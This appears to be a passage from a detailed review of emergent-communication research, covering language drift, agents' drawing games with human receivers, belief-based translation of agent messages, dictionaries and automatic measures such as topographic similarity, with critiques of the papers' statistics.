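The scores are comparable only within a row, because the tasks differed. The clearest risk comes from training the receiver along with the sender, since the receiver can adapt to any change in the sender's language. Having the sender choose among ready-made captions avoids most of the damage to the language, but limits its messages to what the captioner would have written.

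A fixed receiver does not guarantee an improvement. One reason may be that some original captions left little room for it. In the cartoon scenes, the captioner already scored 78%, close to the 81% that people achieved with random human captions, and the retrained captioner was not shown the distractor, so it could not work out which details mattered. ClipCap was not shown the distractors either, but its captions were so vague that mentioning more visible details helped. Molmo was shown the whole photograph, including the objects people might confuse with the target.

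CLIP was also trained on 400 million image-text pairs, compared with the 10,000 cartoon scenes available for the 2020 receiver. A message that works for CLIP may therefore be more likely to work for people. No experiment has varied only the receiver's training data or only the quality of the starting captions, so it is unclear which matters more.

There is also a theoretical argument that some drift is unavoidable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied language models that write out their reasoning before an answer and earn a reward only if the answer is correct. As in a referential game, the reward does not depend on how the text before the answer is worded. They measured drift as the model's KL divergence from human language across both the reasoning and the answer, and proved that any limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model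 can reach.

The proof does not mean that better performance requires strange English. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that becomes almost certain of the right one moves away from the human distribution even if it writes ordinary sentences. Sullivan and Koller count this as drift too, but acknowledge that the proof does not show how much drift a model needs to score well in practice. In the translation game, the networks with the most restrictions on their English also produced the best German.

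## Testing drawings instead of words

The methods for keeping agents' messages readable all rely on a human vocabulary, supplied by captions, language models or a receiver that already knows English. Drawings might not need one, because a few lines in the shape of a dog may remind almost anyone of a dog, even someone who has never learned the word "dog". If agents sent each other drawings, a person might be able to take over as receiver without first learning a code.

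### Resemblance and convention

People seem to recognise drawings without much training. *Visual resemblance and communicative context constrain the emergence of graphical conventions* (Hawkins, Sano and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which infants, and adults from regions with no tradition of making pictures, recognised line drawings of familiar objects. Neural networks that have learned only from photographs can recognise simple drawings too. But styles of depiction differ between cultures, and partners who draw for each other repeatedly start to leave out details. Some philosophers therefore argue that drawings also get their meaning from convention.

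Hawkins and colleagues studied how resemblance and convention work together. They paired up 138 people online and showed both partners the same four chairs, chosen to look alike. One partner drew the target with a mouse, and the other could guess at any point by clicking on a chair. Both then saw the result. Each pair drew one set of four chairs eight times and another set only at the beginning and the end.

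Viewers chose correctly 76% of the time on the first drawings, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Drawings of the repeated chairs then had fewer and fewer strokes, while accuracy on them rose by 14.5 percentage points. Accuracy on the other chairs rose by 7.1 points, so general practice explains only part of the improvement.

The researchers then showed the finished drawings to 223 people who had not played. Some saw one pair's drawings in their original order, and their accuracy improved by 15.8 points over the session. Others saw a mixture of drawings from ten pairs and improved by 5.6 points. The drawings had come to depend partly on a pair's history, as tangram names do. People without that history could still read them, and did slightly better with the later, sparser drawings than with the first ones, though practice could account for that small gain.

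The drawings stayed readable partly because pairs were selective about what they left out. In a second experiment with 65 new pairs, one group of people marked the parts of each chair that set it apart from the other three, and another group marked which parts each drawing showed. As the repeated drawings became sparser, the parts that remained were, on average, more distinctive.

### Twenty straight lines

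In *Learning to Draw*, Mihai and Hare (2021) trained a neural sender to draw its target with 20 straight black lines.

1. A vision network that had already learned to recognise objects processed the sender's photograph, and a further layer reduced the result to 64 numbers.
2. The sender's remaining layers turned these into 80 numbers, which gave the coordinates of both ends of each line.
3. A program drew the lines on a white canvas.
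4. The receiver used the same vision network, followed by layers of its own, to turn the drawing and every candidate photograph into lists of numbers.
5. It computed the dot product of the drawing's list with each photograph's list and picked the photograph with the highest score.

Step 3 needed a special method, because a tiny movement of a line usually leaves purely black or white pixels unchanged, which interrupts backpropagation just as discrete symbols do. Mihai and Hare got round this by shading each pixel according to its distance d from the line:

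R = exp(−d²/σ²).

R is 1 on the line itself and falls smoothly towards 0. With their value of σ², it drops to 37% about one pixel away in a picture 96 pixels wide. The program combines the lines by multiplying,

S = (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − R₂₀),

where S is 1 for a white pixel and 0 for a black one. Every pixel now changes gradually as a line moves, so the receiver's errors can guide the sender's drawing directly.

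The first part of the training objective is the game loss. If x_y is the target's score and x_j is the score of distractor j, then

l_game = Σ_{j≠y} max(0, 1 − x_y + x_j).

A distractor adds to the loss unless the target outscores it by at least 1. If the target scores 3.0, a distractor that scores 2.6 adds 0.6 and one that scores 1.5 adds nothing. The formula does not compare the drawing with the photograph, so any set of lines that the receiver can match to the target gives a low loss.

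Mihai and Hare therefore added a perceptual loss, which penalises a drawing S for looking different from the photograph P to the vision network:

l_perceptual = Σ_l (w_l / (H_l W_l)) Σ_{h,w} ‖Ŝ_hw − P̂_hw‖².

The outer sum covers five layers of the network. Layer l divides an image into a grid of H_l by W_l squares and describes each square with a list of numbers. Ŝ_hw and P̂_hw are the lists for the square in row h and column w, scaled to the same length, and w_l is the weight given to the layer. The loss is small when the lists for the same parts of the drawing and the photograph are similar. When Mihai and Hare used only the first layer or only the second, the drawings were unrecognisable. The three later layers gave the drawings more structure.

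A recognizable drawing doesn't help a person if it resembles the wrong thing. In one experiment, Mihai and Hare trained the sender to make every drawing look like the same picture of a dog, while the agents played with photographs of faces. The agents could still communicate, though less well than when the drawings had to resemble the faces. The receiver must have relied on small differences between the dog-like drawings, and a person would have had no way of knowing which face each drawing stood for.

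### Six people take the receiver's place

In the human test, six people each played 30 rounds in each of five settings, with ten photographs to choose from. In the original game, the program picked the photographs at random from a collection with ten kinds of object. In the object game, each photograph showed a different kind of object. A second group of six played the same rounds but saw the right answer after each choice.

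| Game and training | Lines | Trained receiver | People, no feedback | People, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, game loss only | 20 | 100% | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| Original, both losses | 20 | 93.3% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| Original, both losses | 50 | 100% | 37.2% | 42.8% |
| Object, both losses | 20 | 83.3% | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| Object, both losses | 50 | 90.0% | 38.9% | 41.7% |

When the agents were trained with the game loss alone, the receiver identified the target from the drawings every time. People without feedback chose correctly 15 times out of 180, no better than the 18 or so expected from guessing. So agents can invent an unreadable code as easily with lines as with symbols.

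The perceptual loss raised people's success rate to 38.3%, but the trained receiver got two fewer rounds right out of 30. Corrected for the 10% expected by chance, people's score is (0.383 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.31. This is close to the 0.36 for English words in the two-picture test, which had easier sets of candidates.

People chose a photograph of the right kind of object 55.6% of the time. Guessing would give about 19%, because roughly one distractor in ten shows the same kind of object as the target. If people recognised the kind in 45% of rounds, picked at random among the photographs of that kind, and guessed blindly in the other rounds, they would choose the right kind about 56% of the time and the exact photograph 35% of the time. These figures are very close to the real scores, so people may have learned little from the drawings beyond the kind of object to look for.

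The trained receiver got more information from the drawings than people did, so part of each drawing was still a private code. Agents usually played with 100 photographs, where knowing only the kind of object would lead to success about 10% of the time. Agents trained with both losses succeeded about 70% of the time.

In the object game with 20 lines, people identified the kind of object 23.9% of the time, a corrected score of 0.15, compared with 0.45 in the original game. These scores do not support Mihai and Hare's judgement, based on sample drawings, that the object game made the kind of object easier to recognise. All the drawings in a setting came from a single trained sender, so the gap could also be due to chance in one training run.

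The test had no human sender, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the format. Twenty straight lines without colour may not be enough for anyone to show which of two similar birds is the target.

### Did feedback help?

If people improve when they see the right answers, they may be learning the code. When the agents were trained with the game loss alone, people who got this feedback scored 13.9% and those who didn't scored 8.3%. Mihai and Hare report p < 0.0001 for this difference, meaning that if feedback had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments.

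The counts don't support such a small value. The percentages correspond to 25 and 15 correct choices, each out of 180. A pooled two-proportion test uses the combined success rate, 40 out of 360 or 11.1%, to calculate

z = (0.139 − 0.083) / √(0.111 × 0.889 × (1/180 + 1/180)) ≈ 1.68,

which gives p ≈ 0.09. Mihai and Hare used a t-test, which compares the average scores of the two groups. If the spreads they report (5.4 and 3.0 points) are standard deviations across six people, that test gives p ≈ 0.05.

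Mihai and Hare may have copied the p-value by mistake from their comparison of drawings made with and without the perceptual loss. They report p < 0.0001 there too, and the same t-test does give that value. Or they might have entered the 30 rounds as the sample size instead of the six people, which would bring the p-value for the feedback result below 0.0001. But this mistake would also have made two of the other four feedback comparisons significant, and they report that none were. The individual scores would resolve the discrepancy.

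Even the group with feedback was not clearly better than guessing, with 25 correct choices when 18 would be expected by chance. Groups with feedback scored higher in four of the five settings, and overall they made 303 correct choices out of 900, compared with 264 without feedback. This hints at learning, but in groups of six, a few quick or careful people could produce the same difference.

A study would need about 500 rounds per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 8.3% to 13.9%. That is 17 people playing 30 rounds each if every choice is independent, and more if some people are consistently better than others. The games should also be longer, since Mihai and Hare acknowledge that 30 rounds may be too few to learn the sender's strategy. The study should report the last rounds separately and include several trained senders.

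### A vision network that learned from captions

Mihai and Hare soon obtained much better results with a different vision network. In *Shared Visual Representations of Drawing for Communication* (2021), they replaced the original network, VGG16, with the image half of CLIP, which had learned by matching images to text. They also tested another loss that rewards resemblance:

l_clipdraw = −Σ_t cos(f(t(S)), f(P)).

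Here f is the network's final description of an image, cos measures how similar two descriptions are, and t is a random change of perspective and cropping. The program applies four such changes to each drawing, so the sender has to produce lines that still resemble the photograph when tilted or cropped. Without these changes, this loss did not make the drawings look like the photographs.

| Vision network | Training | People, exact photograph | People, right kind of object |
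|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Game loss only | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| VGG16 | Game and perceptual losses | 38.3% | 55.6% |
| VGG16 | Game and clipdraw losses | 34.0% | 49.3% |
| CLIP | Game loss only | 5.6% | 15.6% |
| CLIP | Game and perceptual losses | 45.3% | 63.3% |
| CLIP | Game and clipdraw losses | 62.7% | 83.3% |

The best sender's 62.7% corresponds to a corrected score of 0.59, nearly twice the earlier 0.31. CLIP by itself made no difference, since people were still guessing when the sender trained only on the game loss. It is hard to say how much of the improvement in the last two rows came from CLIP, because Mihai and Hare also enlarged the layers that produce the lines. This study was small too. The paper mentions six participants, but 62.7% fits 94 correct choices out of 150, which would mean five people.

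These drawings contain no words, but human language still influenced them indirectly. CLIP learned which features of an image matter partly from what people had written about images, and VGG16 learned from human labels. Mihai and Hare said they planned to test a vision network trained without labels, which would show how well drawings can communicate by resemblance without that influence.

### Networks that simplify their drawings

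Human partners begin with detailed drawings and then simplify them. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2021) tried to produce the same change in neural networks in *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game*. Their sender could already sketch the outlines in a photograph, and it drew five strokes at a time for up to seven steps. After each step, the receiver could choose one of three photographs or wait. A correct choice earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, but both amounts shrank by 15% with every step, so the agents earned more for being right early.

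By the end of training, the agents needed an average of 1.03 steps for familiar photographs and succeeded 98% of the time. For a giraffe, the sender drew an exaggerated upright stroke for the neck, even when the giraffe in the photograph had lowered its head. With unfamiliar kinds of object, the agents went back to longer drawings, averaging 3.76 steps.

Qiu and colleagues assessed the drawings on three properties:

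| Property | Meaning | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iconicity | A drawing resembles its photograph | Agents' success with new photographs | 70% for familiar kinds of object, 39% for new kinds |
| Symbolicity | Drawings of different kinds are easy to tell apart | A vision network learned to sort drawings into 30 kinds | More accurate than with the original photographs |
| Semanticity | Similar kinds have similar drawings | Correlation between distances among drawings and distances among the names of the kinds | 0.43 |

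The 39% is weaker than it looks because Qiu and colleagues compare it with a chance level of 25%, which counts waiting as a fourth option. A receiver that picked one of the three photographs at random would score 33%. They also write that training preserved semanticity better than leaving the sender's drawings unchanged, but their figures are 0.43 for the trained sender and 0.55 for the unchanged one.

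All three measurements come from neural networks, and no person had to interpret the drawings. The symbolicity test comes closest to measuring whether a newcomer can learn the code, because the vision network was trained on about 210 labelled drawings before it classified the rest. A person seeing a single upright stroke for the first time would have no such examples and might take it for a lamp post rather than a giraffe.

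### Later tests with people and with strangers

*Emergent Communication in Interactive Sketch Question Answering* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) included people in a task related to a referential game but without candidate pictures. The sender sketches a photograph, and the receiver uses the sketch to answer a question about the photograph. If the receiver is unsure, it can mark areas where it needs more detail.

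Twelve people rated the drawings from 0 (fully understandable) to 1 (impossible to understand). The average rating was 0.998 for drawings from a sender trained only to get the right answers, 0.478 for drawings from one trained only for resemblance, and 0.600 for drawings from one trained for both. Lei and colleagues describe the last two sets of drawings as interpretable, but 0.600 is in the less understandable half of their scale.

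Ten people then took the receiver's place for 300 photographs and questions:

| Type of question | People | Trained receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 66% | 70% |
| Number | 40% | 26% |
| Other | 29% | 38% |

People came close to the trained receiver on some questions and beat it on questions about numbers. But people can often answer a question sensibly without seeing the drawing, and the experiment did not measure how well they did with the question alone. In a separate test, a model trained on colour photographs and poorly suited to drawings still answered 67% of yes-or-no questions correctly, so people's score of 66% is little evidence that they understood the drawings.

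In more recent work with agents, *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) trained 16 separate groups to draw with 20 lines and then had agents from different groups play each other. With handwritten digits and ten candidates, agents that had practised only with themselves succeeded with strangers 22.9% of the time, compared with 89.8% for agents from groups of 256. Agents in large groups have to draw for many different receivers, and their drawings became more like the pictures they stood for. On photographs of objects, which are harder, success with strangers rose from 15.7% to 46.0% in groups of up to 64.

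Kim's result is good evidence that drawings give separate groups' codes something in common, because groups that invented numbered symbols would have had no reason to match each other's choices. The result does not show that people could understand the drawings. The groups all used the same network design and learned from the same pictures, and Kim acknowledges that even the largest groups' drawings still look highly abstract to people.

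## Translating agents' messages for human readers

Researchers can also leave the agents' code as it is and translate it for people. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) built a translator for "neuralese", their name for the messages that neural agents invent. In their experiments, each message was a list of 64 numbers, so there were no separate symbols to look up. The translator replaced the whole list with a short English phrase and could also turn English phrases into messages for the agents.

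Most translation software learns from texts that exist in both languages, but no such texts exist for English and neuralese. Researchers could record what people and agents send in the same situations and treat those messages as translations of each other. This method fails when people and agents communicate different things in the same situation. A car that can't see the other traffic might send its coordinates where a human driver would say "in the intersection".

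Translating a message into the phrase people use most often in the same situation can fail even between two speakers of English. In the slides for their paper, Andreas and colleagues imagine asking people about a difficult piece of mathematics. The most common reply is "yes", but one person says "not sure". This method would translate "not sure" as "yes".

### Comparing what a listener would believe

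Andreas and colleagues treat two messages as having the same meaning if they give a listener the same belief about what the sender saw. Call the sender's observation x_a, the listener's observation x_b and the message z. In a referential game, x_a includes which candidate is the target. Bayes' rule gives the listener's belief:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′_a) p(x′_a, x_b),

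where the sum runs over everything the sender might have seen. The term p(z | x_a) is the probability that a sender who sees x_a will send z. The researchers estimated it with small neural networks, one trained to imitate the agent and another trained on human messages. The same formula therefore works for a list of numbers and for an English phrase.

To translate an agent's message z, the program takes six steps.

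1. It starts with a fixed list of English phrases. For a game with pictures of birds, these were the 50 commonest two-word phrases in people's descriptions.
2. It samples situations from the game, together with other things the sender might have seen in each one.
3. For each situation, it calculates the belief that z would give a listener and the belief that a phrase z′ would give.
4. It measures the difference with the KL divergence, Σ β log(β/β′), which is 0 when the two beliefs are identical.
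5. It averages the divergence over the situations, giving most weight to those in which an agent would be likely to send z and a person would be likely to say z′. The result is the score q(z, z′) = E[KL(β(z, X_b) ‖ β(z′, X_b)) | z, z′].
6. It chooses the phrase with the lowest score, tr(z) = argmin q(z, z′).

Suppose the candidates are a magenta patch and a paler pink one, and each is equally likely to be the target. These made-up probabilities show how the score works:

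| Message | Probability if magenta is the target | Probability if pale pink is the target | Belief that magenta is the target | Divergence from the agent's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's message | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 0 |
| "magenta" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% | 0.07 |
| "pink" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.37 |

The program would choose "magenta". A translator that looked for the most common phrase would choose "pink", because in the rounds where the agent sends this message, people would say "pink" 60% of the time and "magenta" only 28% of the time. But "pink" would not help the listener tell which patch is meant, since people use it equally often for both.

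### Right choices from wrong beliefs

A translator could instead choose whichever phrase leads the listener to act correctly. Andreas and colleagues use a small example to show why they didn't do this. One language has separate words for a square, a hexagon and a circle. The other has only "few", for a shape with few sides, and "many", for both the hexagon and the circle. The sender sees one of the three shapes. The listener sees none, and must pull the lever marked "large" if the shape is the square or the hexagon, and the one marked "small" if it is the circle.

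To preserve belief, the translator should turn "hexagon" into "many". The listener will then think of a hexagon or a circle, which is vague but includes the truth. To preserve the action, it should use "few". The listener will wrongly believe the shape is a square but will pull the correct lever. If the listener always pulls "small" on hearing "many", the two translators produce these results:

| Shape | Preserving belief | Preserving action |
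|---|---|---|
| Square | "few", believes square, pulls "large": correct | "few", believes square, pulls "large": correct |
| Hexagon | "many", believes hexagon or circle, pulls "small": wrong | "few", believes square, pulls "large": correct |
| Circle | "many", believes hexagon or circle, pulls "small": correct | "many", believes hexagon or circle, pulls "small": correct |

The listener who wins every round is misled about every hexagon. The other listener wins only two-thirds of the rounds but never rules out the true shape. An experimenter who looked only at the scores would conclude that the first listener understood the messages better.

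Andreas and colleagues wanted people to work with the agents and also form true beliefs about them, so they chose translations that preserve belief.

In a standard referential game, the listener picks the target from several candidates, so a correct choice usually means a correct belief about which candidate is the target, but a person can still be wrong about what the message means. Suppose an agent sends the same message for anything blue, and someone has translated it as "bird". A person choosing between a blue bird and a red car will pick the right picture and have no reason to doubt the translation. The mistake would show only with other candidates, such as a red bird and a blue car. A human-receiver test is therefore better evidence of understanding if the same message appears with many different distractors.

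### A limit on how much reward translation can lose

Preserving belief also gives some protection against bad choices. Andreas and colleagues proved a guarantee for a simplified game in which the sender sends one message, the listener takes one action, and the reward is between 0 and 1. The listener must choose the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. If q is at most D, then

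expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward with a shared language − √(2D).

The proof starts from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two sets of probabilities can be when their KL divergence is small. On average, the translated belief and the original one can differ by at most √(D/2) in the probability they give to any event. This error can count twice, for a total of 2√(D/2) = √(2D), because the listener may overrate the action it takes and underrate the one it should have taken.

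| D | Largest possible loss of reward |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

Once D reaches 0.5, the guarantee is uninformative, because the reward cannot fall by more than 1 anyway. In a game with two candidates, it becomes uninformative sooner. If the agents always win with each other, a D of 0.125 guarantees a win rate of only 50%, which a person could get by guessing. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives a D of about 0.69, so the guarantee does not limit the loss, and the listener in the example lost every hexagon round.

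The guarantee also requires the situations counted in the score q to be typical of those in which the agent sends its message, a condition the proof leaves out. The score counts only situations in which an agent and a person might use the two messages for the same thing, but the reward depends on every situation in which the agent sends its message. The proof treats the averages over these two sets of situations as equal. Suppose the agent uses one message for a dog shown beside a cat and for a cup shown beside a tree, while people have a word that covers the dog and the tree. The dog rounds match perfectly, and the cup rounds get no weight because people would never use that word for the cup. So q is 0 and the guarantee implies no loss, yet the person picks the tree every time the target is the cup.

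Andreas and colleagues present the guarantee as a source of intuition about ideal games, and they tested the translator separately.

### Colours, birds and cars

The two referential games had two candidates each. In one, the candidates were colours, and the English words came from a large collection of colour names. The other used photographs of birds and people's descriptions of them.

The third task was a driving game on a small grid. Each player steered a car towards a goal without seeing the other car, and the two had to avoid a collision. Pairs of workers on Mechanical Turk played 382 games with messages of one to three words, and the researchers kept 100 of these games for testing.

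To see whether a translation preserved belief, the researchers gave a listener the translated message and two situations, and the listener had to choose the one the sender had been in. When the message was in English, the listener was a "model human", a simple statistical model trained on human data to score how well a phrase fits a situation. Guessing would give 50%. The scores for colours and birds in *Translating Neuralese* and for driving were:

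| Sender and listener | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, no translation | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Person to model human, no translation | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Agent to model human, commonest phrase | 72% | 57% | 45% |
| Agent to model human, belief-based translation | 86% | 75% | 57% |
| Person to agent, commonest message | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Person to agent, belief-based translation | 73% | 60% | 61% |

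Belief-based translation did better in all six comparisons. Some colour translations are easy to follow, such as "magenta", "hot" and "rose" for one message and "olive", "puke" and "pea" for another. The translated driving messages scored 57%, only seven points above guessing, so they had lost most of their information.

The model human did slightly better with translated colour messages (86%) than with people's own words (83%). Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a more effective strategy than the people in the dataset and that translation preserved it. But those people had named one colour at a time, without having to distinguish it from a second, so their words are a weak standard, as the website captions were in the ClipCap experiment.

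The researchers also measured how well the cars drove. They replayed one person's recorded moves and messages, translated the messages into neuralese, and let an agent drive the other car. The recorded driver couldn't react to anything the agent sent, so this tested translation only from English to neuralese.

| Translation | Average reward | Games completed |
|---|---|---|
| None, two agents | 1.93 | 71% |
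| Random | 1.35 | 64% |
| Commonest message | 1.49 | 67% |
| Belief-based | 1.54 | 67% |

Belief-based translation recovered about a third of the reward that random translation had lost, but it barely changed how many games the players completed. Players still completed 64% of their games with random translations, so finishing the task was not good evidence that the agent had understood the driver.

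### What the model human leaves uncertain

Andreas and colleagues compared the model human's judgements with those of real people and found that they matched 83% of the time for colours and 77% for both birds and driving. They took this as evidence that the model was a reasonable proxy for human judgement. Using it also made their experiment easy to repeat.

An agreement rate of 83% is not very reassuring when there are only two options, because two people flipping coins would agree half the time. The real human score could also be quite different. Whenever the model and a person disagree, one of them is right and the other is wrong. For colours, people would score 69% instead of 86% if the model was right in every disagreement, and 97% if it was wrong in as many of them as possible.

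Assuming the same agreement rates hold for translated messages, people could score anywhere in these ranges:

| Task | Model human's score | Lowest possible human score | Human score if disagreements are unrelated to accuracy | Highest possible human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 86% | 69% | 74% | 97% |
| Birds | 75% | 52% | 64% | 98% |
| Driving | 57% | 34% | 54% | 80% |

The same model judged both translation methods, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the scores themselves. If the disagreements are unrelated to accuracy, the belief-based method still leads by about nine points for colours, down from 14.

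The translator and the model human could still share a bias, because the translator relies on a model of how people use words and the model human learned from the same data. If the data contain an odd use of "hot", the translator may choose the word and the model human may interpret it correctly, while a real person is puzzled. Testing the translations on a few dozen people would have avoided this problem. The experiment shows that the translations preserve information that a model of English speakers can use, but not how much of it people would understand.

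### Translating from messages alone

Belief-based translation requires knowing what the sender saw each time a person or an agent sent a message. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to translate without this information. They trained agents to find a photograph among ten and collected the agents' messages, each made of six symbols. They gave a translation program the messages and a separate set of English captions, without indicating which caption went with which message. The program learned to translate messages into English and back by using the patterns in each set of texts to line up the two languages.

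Levy and colleagues describe their work as the first attempt to translate such a code without paired examples, and they list the 2017 work by Andreas and colleagues among the methods that needed them. But Andreas and colleagues say they had no paired messages. Their method did need human and agent messages from the same kinds of situation, so the newer method still requires less.

The program's translations mostly named the main objects but missed finer details. They had BLEU scores of 6 to 9 out of 100 when compared with the closest of five human captions, while messages from agents that communicated at random scored only 0.07. However, the program had learned to write captions, and any plausible caption will share some words with a real one. Comparing each translation with the captions of a different photograph would show how much of the score came from the message.

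How well a photograph's messages were translated in one training run was also unrelated to how well they were translated in another. Levy and colleagues take this as a sign that each pair of agents had invented its own code. A translator for one pair may therefore be useless for another.

### A phrasebook tested on the receiver

With a dictionary, people can look up parts of messages for themselves. In *Speaking Your Language*, Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024) produced a dictionary for agents that refer to things by their position. The sender saw five numbers in a row from a longer sequence, with the target hidden. The receiver saw the whole sequence and had to pick the target from several candidates. The sender could identify the target by its neighbours, as a person might say "the one two places after 18". Messages had three symbols, each from a vocabulary of 26, and all the trained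 pairs succeeded more than 98% of the time.

To find out what a message or part of a message m meant, Lipinski and colleagues measured how strongly it went with each feature c of the sender's view:

NPMI(m, c) = log[p(m, c) / (p(m) p(c))] / [−log p(m, c)].

The score is 1 if m and c always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never occur together. For example, if m and c each occur in 10% of rounds and occur together in 8%, the score is 0.82. When the score passed a threshold, the researchers entered c in the dictionary as the meaning of m.

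They then tested the dictionary by using it to write messages. The program picked entries at random, built a number sequence to match, and sent it to the trained receiver. The receiver would succeed 20% of the time by guessing.

| Dictionary entries used | Average success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole messages for the beginning or end of the sequence | 90% | 94% |
| Whole messages for a number and its position | 36% | 37% |
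| Separate parts for a number and its position | 30% | 78% |
| The part for a number only | 22% | 28% |

The 78% highlighted in the paper's abstract was the best result for any pair of agents, and the average was 30%. The messages with 90% success described only the few targets near the ends of a sequence. Even these scores may be too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the highest translation accuracy and tested only targets that the dictionary could describe.

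Lipinski and colleagues conclude that people can interpret the language, but they did not test any people. The receiver had already been trained on the code, so its success shows that some dictionary entries were accurate, not that a person could use the dictionary to read a message.

A small inconsistency in the paper could mislead a human reader. In the text, a 7 at the start of a message means the target is two places to the right of the number named, but in the example dictionary it means the number is two places to the right of the target. A person who followed the dictionary would look on the wrong side of the number, while the trained receiver would be unaffected. Apart from such mistakes, many of the entries look simple enough for people to use, and a short experiment could test whether they can.

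### Rules extracted automatically

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* presents a four-step algorithm that looks for patterns in messages when researchers already have labels for the pictures.

1. It groups the messages by one property of the pictures, such as the first shape.
2. In each group, it finds positions where every message has the same symbol.
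3. If several positions vary together, it treats them as a combination.
4. It discards positions where the symbol is the same in every group, since these cannot distinguish one property from another.

The researchers tried the algorithm on drawings of two shapes, which could be filled or empty and varied in relative position. In one set of agents' messages, seven of the ten symbols never changed. The other three were all symbol 10 when the two shapes were filled but different from each other. The algorithm found no pattern for relative position, which may help explain why these agents succeeded only 24% of the time.

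The algorithm could also have missed a pattern. If the symbol for "above" depends on which shapes are in the picture, no symbol stays constant across the pictures with that arrangement, and it finds nothing. The answers in the experiment by Kottur and colleagues depended on context in a similar way.

The researchers reported the agents' success, the number of rules, and topographic similarity, but they did not report any test with people. They also did not use the rules to write messages and send them to a trained receiver, as Lipinski and colleagues did with their dictionary. The number of rules therefore measures how many regularities the algorithm found, but not whether anyone could use them to understand a message.

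People would also need to see pictures chosen to challenge the rules. In a second experiment with photographs, the algorithm linked one pattern of symbols to skateboarding. The agents may have been responding to a crouching person or a stretch of pavement, which often appear in photographs of skateboarding. Someone who read the pattern as "skateboarding" could then pick the right photograph many times while misunderstanding the message. A photograph of someone crouching without a skateboard would help reveal the mistake.

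## Automatic measures used in place of human readers

Researchers usually assess an emergent code by computing scores from its messages, without asking anyone to read them. The scores measure properties such as how regular the messages are or how closely the symbols match human categories. Researchers can learn a lot about a code from these scores, but a newcomer may still be unable to read a code that scores perfectly.

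### Why people seldom take part

*A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) surveys 245 papers. Many mention communication with people as a possible use for their methods, but few test it. The review's section on the subject describes only four papers, including Mihai and Hare's drawing game. The section is incomplete because it omits the two-picture test by Lazaridou and colleagues.

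Some later work also uses computed scores to support claims about people. Kato, Ueda and Miyao (2025), in *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?*, asked why people don't group the words of a sentence at random when they interpret it. They trained agents whose receivers grouped symbols at random, and found that the messages for new meanings became harder for these receivers to predict. They call this a high cognitive load, but they measured it in networks. Kim judged how closely agents' drawings resembled their subjects by computing the drawings' similarity to reference drawings.

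Cost is an obvious reason to use automatic measures instead of human readers. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, compared codes from 141 versions of a game, usually with ten training runs for each. Rating every code as many times as the two-picture test rated one sender would take about four million human ratings. A program can score all the codes quickly, and repeatedly during training. Anyone who applies the same formula to the same messages will also get the same result, whereas a new group of people would give slightly different answers.

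### Topographic similarity

Boldt and Mortensen call topographic similarity the most popular measure of compositionality. It measures how far similar things get similar messages, as "red circle" and "red square" share a word. According to *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues took the measure from a 2006 paper by Brighton and Kirby and brought it into research on neural agents in 2018.

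1. For every pair of items i and j, measure the distance d_ij between their meanings, for example by counting the attributes on which they differ.
2. Measure the distance e_ij between their messages. This is usually the edit distance, the smallest number of symbols that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of distances:

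ρ = Σ (d_ij − d̄)(e_ij − ē) / √[Σ (d_ij − d̄)² · Σ (e_ij − ē)²].

The sums run over all pairs, and d̄ and ē are the average distances. A score of 1 means message distance increases linearly with meaning distance. A negative score means similar things tend to have dissimilar messages. Many researchers replace the distances with their ranks before applying the formula.

Suppose two agents have to refer to four objects with two-letter messages. Here are two codes they might develop:

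| Object | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa |
| Red square | ab | bb |
| Blue circle | ba | ba |
| Blue square | bb | ab |

The four objects form six pairs:

| Pair | Distance in meaning | Distance in first code | Distance in second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
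| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first code's distances match the distances in meaning exactly, so it scores 1. For the second code, the sum of the products in the formula is −2/3 and the denominator is 4/3, so the score is −0.5. Using ranks gives the same scores.

Both codes give every object its own message, so a trained receiver can win every round with either. A newcomer who doesn't know what "a" means can't read either code. There are 4! = 24 perfect codes for these objects, and eight of them score 1, because the agents can choose which position is for colour, which letter means red and which letter means circle. Across those eight codes, "aa" stands for each object twice. So someone who sees "aa" and knows only that the code scores 1 has a one in four chance of picking the right object, the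 same as by guessing.

Structure helps a newcomer only once someone has given them some examples. If they know the code is compositional and learn that "aa" is the red circle and "ab" the red square, they can work out that the first letter gives the colour, and then read the other two messages. In a code with no pattern, they would need a third example. Structure saves more examples when there are more objects, as with Kirby's 27 pictures.

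### Different measures, different rankings

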